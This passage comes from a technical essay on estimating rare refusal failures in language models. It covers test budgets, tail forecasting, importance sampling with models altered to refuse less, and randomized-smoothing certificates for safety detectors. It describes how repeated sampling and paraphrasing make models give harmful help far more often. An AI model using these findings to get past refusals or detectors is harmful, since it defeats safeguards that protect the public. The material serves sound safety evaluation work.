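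Ashmore's argument depends on the type of software. If the requirement is a rate per hour of operation, supporting the same claim takes 4.61 million hours of testing, which he considers barely plausible. Butler and Finelli had already accounted for this difference. They calculated that, with tests lasting a tenth of a second each, the expected test time for their strictest requirement is 16 days if the system receives one input a month, but 1.14 million years if it receives ten inputs a second.

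A refusal test is like the first kind of system because the tester doesn't have to wait for requests to arrive. If a model takes ten seconds to respond and the tester runs 1,000 conversations at once, three million trials take about eight hours. Those trials could support a bound of one failure in a million, provided the tester has three million suitable prompts and a way to judge the responses. At the same rate, a bound of one in a billion would take nearly a year.

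### What three million refusals would require

Judging the responses may take longer than generating them. In Ashmore's system, the software alone could run about a million cases per second, but checking the answers reduced this to 320 per second. A person who spent one minute on each of three million responses would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, so an automatic judge is the only realistic choice. If it wrongly flags one acceptable response in 1,000, a person has to examine 3,000 responses, which takes about a week.

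Failures that the judge misses are a harder problem. To estimate how many there are, the tester needs known examples of such failures, and failures that occur once in a million trials provide very few. Invented examples or examples from weaker models may be easier for the judge to recognize, which would make the estimate too low. Littlewood and Strigini expected doubt about whether failures are detected to become the main doubt once large numbers of tests were easy to run.

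The prompts must also be independent. To produce three million, a tester might write 10,000 requests and generate 300 variants of each. If the variants of a request always pass or fail together, the test contains only 10,000 independent trials, and the bound is one in 3,340. If the correlation between results for variants of the same request is 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives a bound of about one in 108,000, still nine times higher than the tester wanted. Three million requests that could fail for unrelated reasons are much harder to produce than three million variants, which a computer can generate in a few hours.

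Tests must also match real use far more closely than they would for a modest claim. If the model might fail on every request in an untested form, those forms must make up less than one in a million harmful requests. Checking this would take a sample of millions of real harmful requests, collected by a filter that misses almost none. A close match is easier to achieve for an aircraft control program, because engineers can describe its sensors and operating conditions in advance.

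Finally, the result applies only to the system that was tested. Zhao counts the model's weights, system prompt, sampling settings, filters and routing as parts of that system, and cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found substantial changes in ChatGPT's behavior between versions only months apart. If any of these parts changes every month, a developer who follows Littlewood's rule needs three million fresh refusals each month. Evidence from the previous version could reduce that number, but only if the developer can justify assuming that the update did not make refusals worse. Aircraft software often stays in service for long periods without major changes, so its operating record can eventually support a stronger claim than any test before release.

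### A thousand failures in a billion requests

A failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures, on average, over a billion harmful requests. How quickly a service receives that many depends on its total traffic and the share that is harmful. The table below uses one billion total requests a day, a round figure at the low end of the estimate by Jones and colleagues. The harmful shares are assumptions because there is no large public collection of real attack traffic.

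| Share of requests that seek the harm | Such requests per year | Failures per year at one in a million | Clean trials needed to show at most one failure per year on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.65 billion | 3,650 | 11 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 365 million | 365 | 1.1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.5 million | 37 | 110 million |
| 1 in a million | 365,000 | 0.4 | 1.1 million |

The first rows might describe all harmful requests, including abusive messages and minor fraud, while the last row might describe requests for serious help with a weapon capable of mass casualties. A single failure matters far more in the last row, but those requests are rarer, so far fewer trials are required. A developer should therefore calculate the requirement separately for each type of harm, since a single target for all harmful requests would be needlessly strict for some and too loose for others.

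In every row, the last column is three times the number of relevant requests in a year. This follows from the rule of three, under which a tester needs about 3N failure-free trials to show an average of at most one failure in N requests. If the test prompts come from the service's own traffic, collecting them therefore takes three years, whatever the share of harmful requests. The model would probably have been replaced by then. To finish sooner, the tester has to write or generate most of the prompts, and must then justify the assumption that they represent real requests.

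Running prompts in parallel therefore helps less than it first appears to. A tester can reproduce years of one person's requests in minutes, but the deployed model also answers many people in parallel. Butler and Finelli could test their slow system quickly because it received only one input a month in use, whereas a popular AI service may receive hundreds of harmful requests in the time it takes to judge one response.

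When nobody can demonstrate the required rate before release, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that regulators could set a less strict requirement for a system's early life and openly treat the decision as one about acceptable risk. For a language model, this could mean releasing it to a limited group, checking its responses for failures, and expanding access only while none are found. Their result on even odds applies to each expansion. If a new stage involves as many harmful requests as all earlier testing and use combined, the uniform prior gives about a 50 percent chance of at least one failure in that stage, even if the kinds of request stay the same.

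## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

One response per prompt reveals little about p(x), the probability that the model fails on prompt x. Several methods estimate failure rates too low for direct testing to demonstrate, either by measuring p(x) more closely or by using the probabilities inside the model.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose Model A fails once in 1,000 responses to each harmful prompt. Model B fails once in ten responses to 1 percent of the prompts and never fails on the others. Both have an average failure rate of 0.1 percent.

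If the tester draws prompts at random and samples one response to each, every trial has a 0.1 percent chance of failure with either model. Each model therefore has a 59 percent chance of passing 520 trials, and no number of such trials can distinguish them.

Sampling the same prompt 1,000 times gives very different results.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
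| Chance of passing 520 prompts, one response each | 59% | 59% |
| Chance that 1,000 responses to a random prompt include a failure | 63% | 1% |
| Average number of failures in 1,000 responses to a prompt that can fail | 1 | 100 |

A tester can see the difference with far fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt. If the tester samples 30 responses to each of 300 prompts, each model produces about nine failures on average. Model A's failures nearly all occur on different prompts, while Model B's occur on about three prompts, with about three failures on each.

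The difference matters if people can repeat a request. With Model A, someone who sends any harmful request 1,000 times will probably get harmful help. With Model B, repetition works for only one request in 100, but for that request, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65 percent of the time.

### Ten thousand responses to the same request

Some models that refuse almost every harmful request on the first attempt give harmful answers to many of them after enough attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. For each request, they sampled one response at temperature 0, then 10,000 at temperature 1.

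| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in the single response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's false alarms could explain some of the increase. If a judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, a model that never failed would still seem to fail at least once on 63 percent of requests. The result for Olmo suggests a lower rate. Even if every flagged Olmo response were a false alarm, the rate would be about one in 50,000, which would account for about 18 percentage points of each model's figure, far less than the 74 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. But the rate may differ between models because they word their refusals differently.

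The right-hand column is also a poor guide to ordinary use. If a request gets harmful help only once in 10,000 responses, most people would give up long before it worked. The figure matters more if someone can use a program to send the request thousands of times.

### Fitting a line to the highest failure probabilities

Jones and colleagues use measured values of p(x) to forecast how high p(x) will get among many more prompts than the tester has tried. They first convert each p(x) to a score:

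score = −log(−log p(x)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p(x). It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.53 for 1 percent and 0.37 for 50 percent, and it has no upper limit as p(x) approaches 100 percent.

The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score follows a straight line:

log(share of prompts above the score) = a × score + b.

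The tester estimates a and b by ordinary least squares from the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest p(x) among n prompts, the tester sets the share to 1/n, solves for the score and converts it back to a probability.

Suppose a tester measures p(x) for 1,000 prompts. The highest value is one in 10,000, which gives a score of −2.22, and the tenth highest is one in a million, which gives −2.63. So about one prompt in 1,000 reaches a score of −2.22, and about one in 100 reaches −2.63. Along a line through these two points (the real method fits all ten of the highest values), the score rises by 0.41 for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

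| Number of prompts | Score | Highest p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion (forecast) | 0.21 | 45% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts with the highest measured values. If the highest value had been one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the same calculation would give 0.03 percent for 100,000 prompts, about a fiftieth of the figure in the table. Fitting all ten points makes the line less dependent on the highest one, but ten prompts are still few for a forecast about a billion.

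The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values among many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues assume their scores lead to one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives the line above. They support this assumption by analogy with scaling laws, the regular patterns in how language models improve with more training, and by showing how well the line fits their data. Neither argument proves that the line continues beyond the data. If another of the three shapes applied, p(x) might level off below 100 percent or rise faster than forecast.

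The assumption also rules out a worst-case guarantee. A rising straight line eventually passes every score, so the method always predicts that, with enough prompts, some p(x) will exceed any threshold below 100 percent. It can forecast how many prompts that will take but cannot show that every prompt stays below the threshold.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p(x) among another 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse.

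For most of the experiment, p(x) was the probability that the model would answer with one fixed harmful sentence. The researchers could calculate it from the model's probabilities without sampling responses. But a model can word harmful help in many other ways, so this figure can be far below the true failure probability.

Across these settings, the forecast of the highest p(x) was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues report a higher figure, 86 percent, for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

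The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the other 28 percent must typically have been off by a factor of at least 3,000. In many of these misses, the predicted and actual probabilities were probably both tiny, because the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. The typical error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to a factor of about 22 with 1,000.

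The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time. An unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time, so the method is somewhat cautious. But it is much less reliable than a 95 percent upper confidence bound. A developer could add a safety margin, but they would need to know how large the errors are for the new model and its requests to choose its size.

Jones and colleagues compared their line with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They used both methods to estimate the share of queries whose p(x) exceeded a threshold that few or no test queries had reached. The line was typically off by a factor of six or seven, and the bell curve by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. The bell curve describes typical queries, which are a poor guide to the highest values. Forecasts from the same measurements can therefore differ greatly depending on the assumed shape of the tail.

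A smaller experiment came closer to a refusal test. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, for up to 10,000 queries, and counted a response as harmful if it contained a particular keyword. They looked at cases where no query in the smaller set had a p(x) above 50 percent but at least one in the larger set did. A developer would most want to know about these cases, and the method failed to predict 25 percent of them.

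All these tests depended on the evaluation queries and later queries coming from the same distribution, which may not be true in real use. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Nobody has checked the method over a millionfold increase, such as from 1,000 queries to a billion.

The 520 refusals cannot support such a forecast, because one response per prompt gives no useful estimate of each p(x). Sampling each prompt 100 times would take 52,000 responses, and the smallest nonzero estimate would be 1 percent. If fewer than ten prompts produced any failure, the tester could not place ten points on the line. Repeated sampling can therefore fail for the most reliable models, for which developers most need a forecast.

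### Sampling from a less safe version

Importance sampling can estimate a very small p(x) without waiting for the tested model to fail. The tester samples responses from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. To correct for the alteration, the tester weights each response by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the altered version.

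Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Probability under the tested model | Probability under the altered version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful text | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 |
| Second harmful text | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 |
| Refusal | 99.99% | 40% | 2.5 |

The true p(x) is 0.01 percent. If the tester draws ten responses from the altered version and gets the first text four times, the second twice and the refusal four times, the estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses divided by ten:

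(4 × 0.0002 + 2 × 0.0001) / 10 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

The tested model would produce one failure per 10,000 responses on average. In this example, the tester could have added the probabilities of the two harmful texts without sampling, but a real model has far too many possible harmful texts to list. The tester can calculate the probability of each text only after that text has appeared.

The method can be very inaccurate if the altered version rarely produces the harmful texts that the tested model is most likely to write. Suppose there is a third harmful text, with a probability of 0.09 percent under the tested model and 0.1 percent under the altered version. The true p(x) is then 0.1 percent. Ten responses will miss the third text 99 percent of the time, giving an estimate of about 0.01 percent, which is ten times too low. In the remaining 1 percent of tests, the third text appears with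 a weight of 0.9 and raises the estimate to about 9 percent. The estimates are right on average, but almost every one is too low, and nothing in the ten responses behind it reveals the error.

False alarms are also more damaging than in an ordinary test. The refusal in the table has a weight of 2.5. If the judge wrongly flags one such refusal in a sample of 500 responses, the estimate rises by 0.5 percentage points, which is 50 times the true rate of 0.01 percent.

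### Estimates near one in 10,000 from 500 responses

Angell and colleagues create the altered version by changing the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often. They keep it close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities, and they automatically choose the settings expected to give the most stable estimates. On the 313 StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted responses per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling and can estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that failure rate, 500 ordinary responses would contain no failures 95 percent of the time.

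The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because 10,000 ordinary responses are too few to give an accurate reference value. If exactly one is harmful, the two-sided 95 percent interval for p(x) runs from 0.00025 to 0.056 percent, so its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end. The comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no failure. Some of the importance-sampling estimates were as low as five in a trillion. An estimate that low could mean that failures are extremely rare, or that the altered version missed the most likely harmful answers.

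Small changes in wording often changed p(x) by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found this by having another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. They then checked 100 requests with ordinary sampling, taking 100 responses to the original wording of each and 100 to its paraphrase with the highest estimated p(x). The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11 to 61 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4.

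These increases describe the worst of 25 paraphrases, so a typical paraphrase would have a smaller effect. Some paraphrases also softened the request, including one that dropped the user's admission that a credit card dispute was meant to trick a shop. Still, the results show that an accurate p(x) for one wording can be a poor estimate for another.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the highest p(x) among new requests. If F(τ) is the share of tested requests with p(x) no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

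1 − F(τ)^n.

Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30 percent of the 7,725 paraphrases to the test and predicted the rest accurately. But the test included about seven or eight paraphrases of each request, so nearly every "new" prompt reworded a request already in the test. Their formula also predicts no risk for any τ above the highest p(x) in the test, because F(τ) is then 1. The line that Jones and colleagues fit extends beyond the highest measured value, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates of p(x) as inputs for it.

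Importance sampling provides an estimate but no guarantee unless the tester can bound how much probability the altered version might have missed. A tester who doubts the altered version could draw half of the 500 responses from the original model. If none of those 250 is harmful, they give an upper bound of 1.2 percent on p(x) that doesn't depend on the altered version. However, that bound is 120 times the one-in-10,000 rate the method is meant to measure.

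The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester with only a chat interface cannot use it. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-message requests and on models that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

### Searching for the rare input

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a single prompt leads to a harmful response. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had studied a different case, where the model always gives the same response to a given input but only a tiny share of inputs produce the unwanted output.

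The researchers tested very small models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were strings of independently drawn word fragments, and the unwanted output was a single fragment. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions, then selected outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

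Two of the methods used importance sampling, favoring inputs likely to produce the rare output. The others fitted a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and extended it to rare outputs. One of these split each record of the model's internal activity into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them in every possible pair. This turned n records into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate, but the recombination method also did better than ordinary sampling.

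Wu and Hilton could check their results against reliable values at much lower probabilities than Angell and colleagues could. But they also adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to outputs whose true probabilities they knew. A refusal tester would not know the true probabilities of failures that occur once in a billion responses, and so could not fit the formula to them. Estimating the probability of a single token from a four-layer model is also much simpler than estimating that of a long harmful answer from a commercial model.

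Importance sampling over inputs works only if the search finds inputs that make the model fail. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. A search would find nothing, so the estimate would probably be zero, even though the true probability is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random. A language model that gave harmful help only when the request contained a long secret code would cause a similar problem. So an estimate of zero from a failed search gives no upper bound on the failure rate. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that use the model's internal activity and do not need an example of the failure.

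### Adding up the continuations of one prompt

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) proposes bounded continuation analysis, which calculates part of p(x) without random sampling. The method builds a tree of possible responses to one prompt, keeping only the most likely word fragments at each step. After a fixed number of steps, a judge labels every branch. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches gives the tree's share of p(x).

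For example, suppose a model starts with a refusal 80 percent of the time, with an offer to help 15 percent of the time and in some other way 5 percent of the time. A refusal always stays safe. After an offer to help, the response becomes harmful 60 percent of the time, stays safe 30 percent of the time and continues in some other way 10 percent of the time. If the analysis drops both "other" branches, the harmful total is

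15% × 60% = 9%.

The dropped branches have a total probability of 5% + 15% × 10% = 6.5%. The true figure would be 9% if they were all safe and 15.5% if they were all harmful. If the judge is right, the true figure for this prompt, up to the last step of the tree, must lie in this range, which has no sampling error.

Such a guarantee is too loose for rare failures unless the tree covers nearly all the probability. Kapoor and colleagues aim to keep 99 percent of the probability at each step. Over eight steps, the depth they used in some experiments, this leaves up to 7.7 percent unexamined, so the true failure rate could be that high even if no branch in the tree is harmful. A tester could support the same limit by sampling 38 ordinary responses and finding no failures.

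The coverage can be much lower, because those experiments kept at most two fragments per step. If the two most likely fragments had a combined probability of 90 percent at each step, eight steps would cover 43 percent. The judge also has only about eight fragments from which to decide whether a response is harmful, and later text can change the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to 100 harmful requests and four small open models. None of the models gave a harmful answer at temperature zero, but their harmful totals ranged from 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.211 for Mistral 7B. The method found a difference between the models that testing a single response at temperature zero missed, but ordinary random sampling would probably have found it too. If Mistral's average p(x) is close to 0.211, one random response to each of the 100 requests would produce about 21 failures.

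In a separate check, Kapoor and colleagues compared the totals for 540 prompts per model with the share of 100 sampled responses that a different judge labeled harmful. The rank correlation was between 0.53 and 0.73, where 1 would mean both measures ranked the prompts identically. The totals are useful for choosing which prompts to examine more closely, but the correlation does not show that they equal the true p(x).

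### The chance of a new kind of failure

Testers who find several failures may want to know how likely the next trial is to reveal a kind of failure they have not yet seen. Good-Turing estimation gives an answer that does not require knowing how many kinds exist. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and it also bears Alan Turing's name. The estimate is

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of trials.

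If a tester runs 10,000 trials and finds 12 kinds of failure, five of them only once, the estimated chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is 5/10,000, or 0.05 percent. The reasoning is that if the tester set aside each trial in turn and compared it with the rest, exactly five would show a kind of failure that appears in none of the others.

The estimate can help a developer predict how much a round of repairs will achieve. Suppose two models each fail 20 times in 10,000 trials, a rate of 0.2 percent. The first model's failures are all of one kind, so the estimated chance of a new kind is zero, and repairing that kind should remove most of the risk. The second model's failures are of 20 different kinds, so the estimate is 0.2 percent, equal to the observed failure rate, and repairing all 20 may hardly lower that rate.

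The estimate depends on how the tester defines a kind of failure. If every wording counts as a separate kind, almost every failure is unique and the estimate is close to the whole failure rate. If the tester groups failures into a few broad categories, the estimate may be zero. The tester should therefore define the kinds before looking at the results.

If the model has refused all 520 requests, no kind of failure has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new kind is 0/520, or zero. This estimate provides no extra reassurance, because any failure would now be of a new kind. The chance of a new kind therefore equals the average failure rate, which the rule of three already limits to 0.57 percent.

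The known error bounds for Good-Turing estimation are much too loose to improve on this. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, cite a result that the estimate differs from the true value by at most 1/n on average over many tests, or 0.19 percentage points for 520 trials. But that limits only the average error, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For a single test, they cite this bound, which holds with probability greater than 1 − δ:

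2/n + √(2 ln(3/δ)/n) × (1 + 2 ln(3n/δ)).

With 520 trials and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 2.7, or 270 percent, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. With a million trials it gives about 11 percent, while the rule of three gives 0.0003 percent if none of the trials produces a failure.

Good-Turing estimation is more useful after a clean test if the tester applies it to the requests instead of the failures. Suppose the 520 requests are a random sample of real harmful traffic, and the tester groups them into forms by language and style of disguise. If 40 forms appear only once, about 7.7 percent (40/520) of harmful requests take forms that the sample missed. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the typical error of such an estimate is at most about 0.79/√n, or 3.4 percentage points here. The rule-of-three bound already allows for these missing forms,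 as long as they don't become more common.

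## Average-case and worst-case guarantees

The 0.57 percent bound and the forecasts of rare failures describe prompts drawn from some distribution. A worst-case guarantee would limit p(x) for every wording in a stated set, including wordings nobody has tried. A tester with black-box access, who sees only the model's responses, cannot give such a guarantee without testing the whole set.

### Why a black-box test cannot clear every wording

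Suppose a tester wants to show that a model refuses all 95 trillion versions of the request with 20 places and five choices for each. The argument that testing fewer versions cannot show this has four steps.

1. The tester sees only the model's responses to the tested prompts.
2. If the test leaves out even one version, a second model could behave exactly like the first on every tested prompt and give harmful help on the omitted version.
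3. The two models would produce the same test results.
4. The results therefore cannot show that the tested model is safe on the omitted version.

This remains true when responses are random, because the second model can have the same p(x) as the first on every tested prompt, which makes any set of results equally likely from either model. Choosing each prompt based on earlier responses doesn't help either, because the tester would choose the same prompts for both models.

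A tester who chooses 520 prompts at random has about a one in 183 billion chance of finding the failing version. To have a 95 percent chance, the tester would have to try 95 percent of all versions.

The argument does not invalidate bounds on the average failure rate. A model that always failed on 1 percent of the versions would almost certainly fail at least once in 520 random trials. A model that failed on only one version would almost certainly pass all 520, but its average failure rate would be so close to zero that the 0.57 percent bound would still be correct.

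### What would defeat the argument

Training usually changes a model's responses to many prompts at once, so a real model is unlikely to refuse every version of a request except one. To turn this into a guarantee, a tester needs a numerical limit, called a Lipschitz condition, on how much p(x) can change between similar wordings. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest this condition in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* as one way to get stronger guarantees.

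Suppose that changing the choice at one of the 20 places can raise p(x) by at most 0.1 percentage points. If p(x) is at most 1 percent for a tested version, it is at most 1.4 percent for every version that differs from it in up to four places. About 1.3 million versions are that close, so covering all 95 trillion would take at least 72 million tested versions. Showing that p(x) is at most 1 percent takes 299 refusals per tested version, or about 22 billion in total.

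The tester would also need a reason to believe the 0.1-point figure. The same black-box test cannot establish it, because the largest jump might lie between two untested versions. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrases often changed p(x) by several orders of magnitude, which gives little reason to expect a small limit.

Every model has a maximum input length, so the set of possible prompts is finite, but it is usually too large to test completely. With a vocabulary of 50,257 word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 fragments. A developer can make the set small enough to test by restricting what users can enter, although few people would want a chatbot with only menus. A product with six menus of five options each accepts only 15,625 different requests. If the tester submits each request 299 times, for a total of 4.7 million responses, and the model always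 refuses, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that p(x) is at most 1 percent for every request. This is a true worst-case guarantee. The tester doesn't have to correct for the number of requests, because a single request with p(x) above 1 percent would by itself produce at least one non-refusal more than 95 percent of the time.

Someone who can read the model's weights can attempt a proof as well as run tests. One technique, interval bound propagation, starts with a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each part of the network could take. If the final range excludes the unwanted output, no input in the starting range can produce it. Chen and colleagues consider such methods hard to scale to large models. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) add that methods based on the weights lose a great deal of precision and that outsiders cannot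 use them on proprietary models. Proving refusal robustness from the weights would require a method that works on a full-size model and a definition of harmful help precise enough to use in the proof.

### Why "never fails" needs a threshold

A language model calculates a score z for every fragment in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities:

probability of fragment i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j).

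A language model computes the probability of each token with an exponential, which is always positive, so every possible text has some chance of appearing. If each of the 300 tokens in a harmful text has a probability of at least one in a million, the whole text has a probability of at least 10^-1800. Nobody will ever see an event that rare, but it makes p(x), the probability of a harmful response to prompt x, greater than zero for every prompt. The claim that such a model never fails is therefore false, whatever the test results.

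A worst-case claim about this kind of model therefore has to name a threshold τ as well as a set of prompts. The right threshold depends partly on how often someone can repeat a request. If a person can send the same prompt 10,000 times and the developer will accept a 1 percent chance of at least one failure, τ has to be about one in a million. With ordinary sampling, it takes about three million refusals to support that threshold for a single prompt.

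Some products exclude unlikely tokens when sampling, which can reduce the failure probability p(x) to exactly zero for some prompts. At temperature zero, p(x) is either 0 or 1 apart from numerical noise, so capping it at any threshold below 1 is equivalent to requiring that the model never fail on x.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the black-box argument by changing the system so that it randomly edits each prompt before evaluating it. These edits force the system to treat similar prompts partly alike. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers. Chen and colleagues apply it to detectors, which are language models instructed to label a request safe or unsafe.

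The version that uses blanks works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the prompt. In each copy, replace every word fragment with a blank with probability β, for example 10 percent.
2. Have another model fill in the blanks, then have the detector label the repaired copy.
3. Count how many copies the detector flags as unsafe, and use the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate a lower bound L on the true detection rate.
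4. Subtract the largest drop that changing d fragments of the prompt could cause.
5. If the result is still above the rate at which the system blocks a prompt, the system blocks every prompt that differs from the original in up to d fragments.

The fourth step depends on how often the blanks hide all the changes. If someone changes d fragments, the blanks cover every changed position with probability β^d. The remaining text is then the same as in a copy of the original, so the detector treats the two alike. In all other copies, the method assumes the worst, which is that the detector would flag the original but not the altered prompt. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore

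L − (1 − β^d).

If the detector flags 995,000 of a million copies, the lower bound on its detection rate is 99.48 percent at 99 percent confidence. With β at 10 percent, the guarantee shrinks quickly.

| Fragments changed | Chance that blanks hide every change | Guaranteed detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.48% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.48% |
| 3 | 0.1% | None |

Chen and colleagues block a prompt if its detection rate is above 0.0046 percent, or about one copy in 22,000. At that threshold, the certificate in this example has a radius of two, meaning that it covers any two changes but not three.

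The certificate cannot be stronger unless the tester knows more about the detector. Chen and colleagues prove this by constructing a detector that matches the measured rate on the original prompt and does exactly as badly on the altered one as the formula allows. When the random edits are blanks, such a detector would label a copy safe whenever the copy contained one of the changed fragments. This is the black-box argument applied only to the part of the system that the random edits do not control. Chen and colleagues suggest that measuring the detection rate at several reference prompts could rule out some of these artificial detectors, but nobody yet has an efficient way to do the resulting calculation.

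### How far the certificates reach

Chen and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench and a million random copies of each. Their experiments on several detectors and settings together took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. At the same rate of copies per request, a single configuration would require 520 million copies for the 520 requests in the running example.

They tested three kinds of random edit: blanks, replacement with other random fragments, and replacement of single characters. The table gives each detector's average radius, measured in characters in the last row and in fragments in the others.

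| Random edit | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Random fragments | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| Random characters | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

Each certificate has up to a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong could reach about 40 percent.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues left the first ten fragments of each request untouched, added padding at the end, and certified only changes after those ten fragments. The average radius for Llama 3 8B rose to 6.41 with random fragments. This radius is the number of replacements within the padded region, and it does not mean that the detector withstands every possible addition of six fragments.

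The results depend on the very low blocking threshold. Averaged over three of the detectors, the radius with blanks is 1.64 fragments at a threshold of 0.0046 percent and 1.15 at 0.1 percent. It is zero at 10 percent, because with β also at 10 percent, even a perfect detector can guarantee at most a 10 percent detection rate after one change. More blanks are more likely to hide a change, but they also remove the words that make a request recognizably harmful. For Llama 3 8B, raising β from 10 to 50 percent cut the average radius from 1.82 to 0.94.

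Such a low threshold could also block harmless requests. Chen and colleagues chose it by testing the detector on a set of harmless prompts, with 100,000 copies of each. When the detector flagged none of a prompt's copies, the 99 percent upper bound on that prompt's false-alarm rate was 0.0046 percent. Because they used these same prompts to choose the threshold, the bound doesn't show how often the system would block other harmless requests.

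Using the threshold in everyday service also requires checking many copies of each request. If an altered prompt has a detection rate of 0.48 percent, a service has to check about 620 copies for a 95 percent chance that the detector flags at least one. At 0.0046 percent, it would have to check about 65,000. The certificate applies to the exact detection rate, so a service that checks only a few copies of each request doesn't get the full guarantee.

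A certificate for the detector also does not cover how the model responds to a prompt that gets through. Chen and colleagues describe how to apply smoothing to the responses directly, but the guarantee would be very weak. Suppose the system put blanks in each prompt once, with β at 10 percent, and responded to the repaired copy. Even if every copy of the original led to a refusal, the method could guarantee only a 10 percent refusal rate after one change. The threshold on p(x) would be 90 percent.

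### Does edit distance capture rewording?

A radius of two covers every prompt that differs from the original in at most two positions. For a 12-fragment prompt and a vocabulary of 50,257 fragments, that is about 167 billion prompts. Most of these are nonsense, and very few are natural rewordings of the request. The request with 20 places has 95 trillion versions, and at most 3,121 of them differ from any given version in two fragments or fewer.

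Replacing "poison" with "protect" in "How can I poison my neighbor's dog?" makes the question harmless with a single edit. The original question can also be reworded as "What could I put in the food of the dog next door to kill it?", which shares almost none of its words. The edit distance is therefore larger for the rewording that keeps the meaning than for the edit that changes it. The certificates do not cover insertions or deletions, and inserting a word at the start would move every later word to a new position.

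Increasing the radius would not solve this problem. For each of the 50 requests, Chen and colleagues estimated the fewest fragments that someone would have to change to remove the harmful meaning. On average, a request could keep its harmful meaning through any 2.12 changes, only slightly more than the 2.02 they certified for GPT-4o. A much larger radius would therefore include harmless prompts that the detector would have to flag.

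This may have happened in one experiment, where GPT-4o filled in the blanks and the average radius rose to 2.76. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after someone has changed the words that made it harmful. Part of the larger certificate may therefore cover requests that the system has no reason to block.

Edit distance suits typing errors and small changes to a fixed template better than ordinary rewording. For rewording, a tester would need a measure that treats two prompts as close when they ask for the same thing, and random edits that turn one such prompt into another. Chen and colleagues also suggest editing important words differently from unimportant ones, but they consider proving a tight guarantee for such edits an open problem.

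### Bounds over a programmed family of prompts

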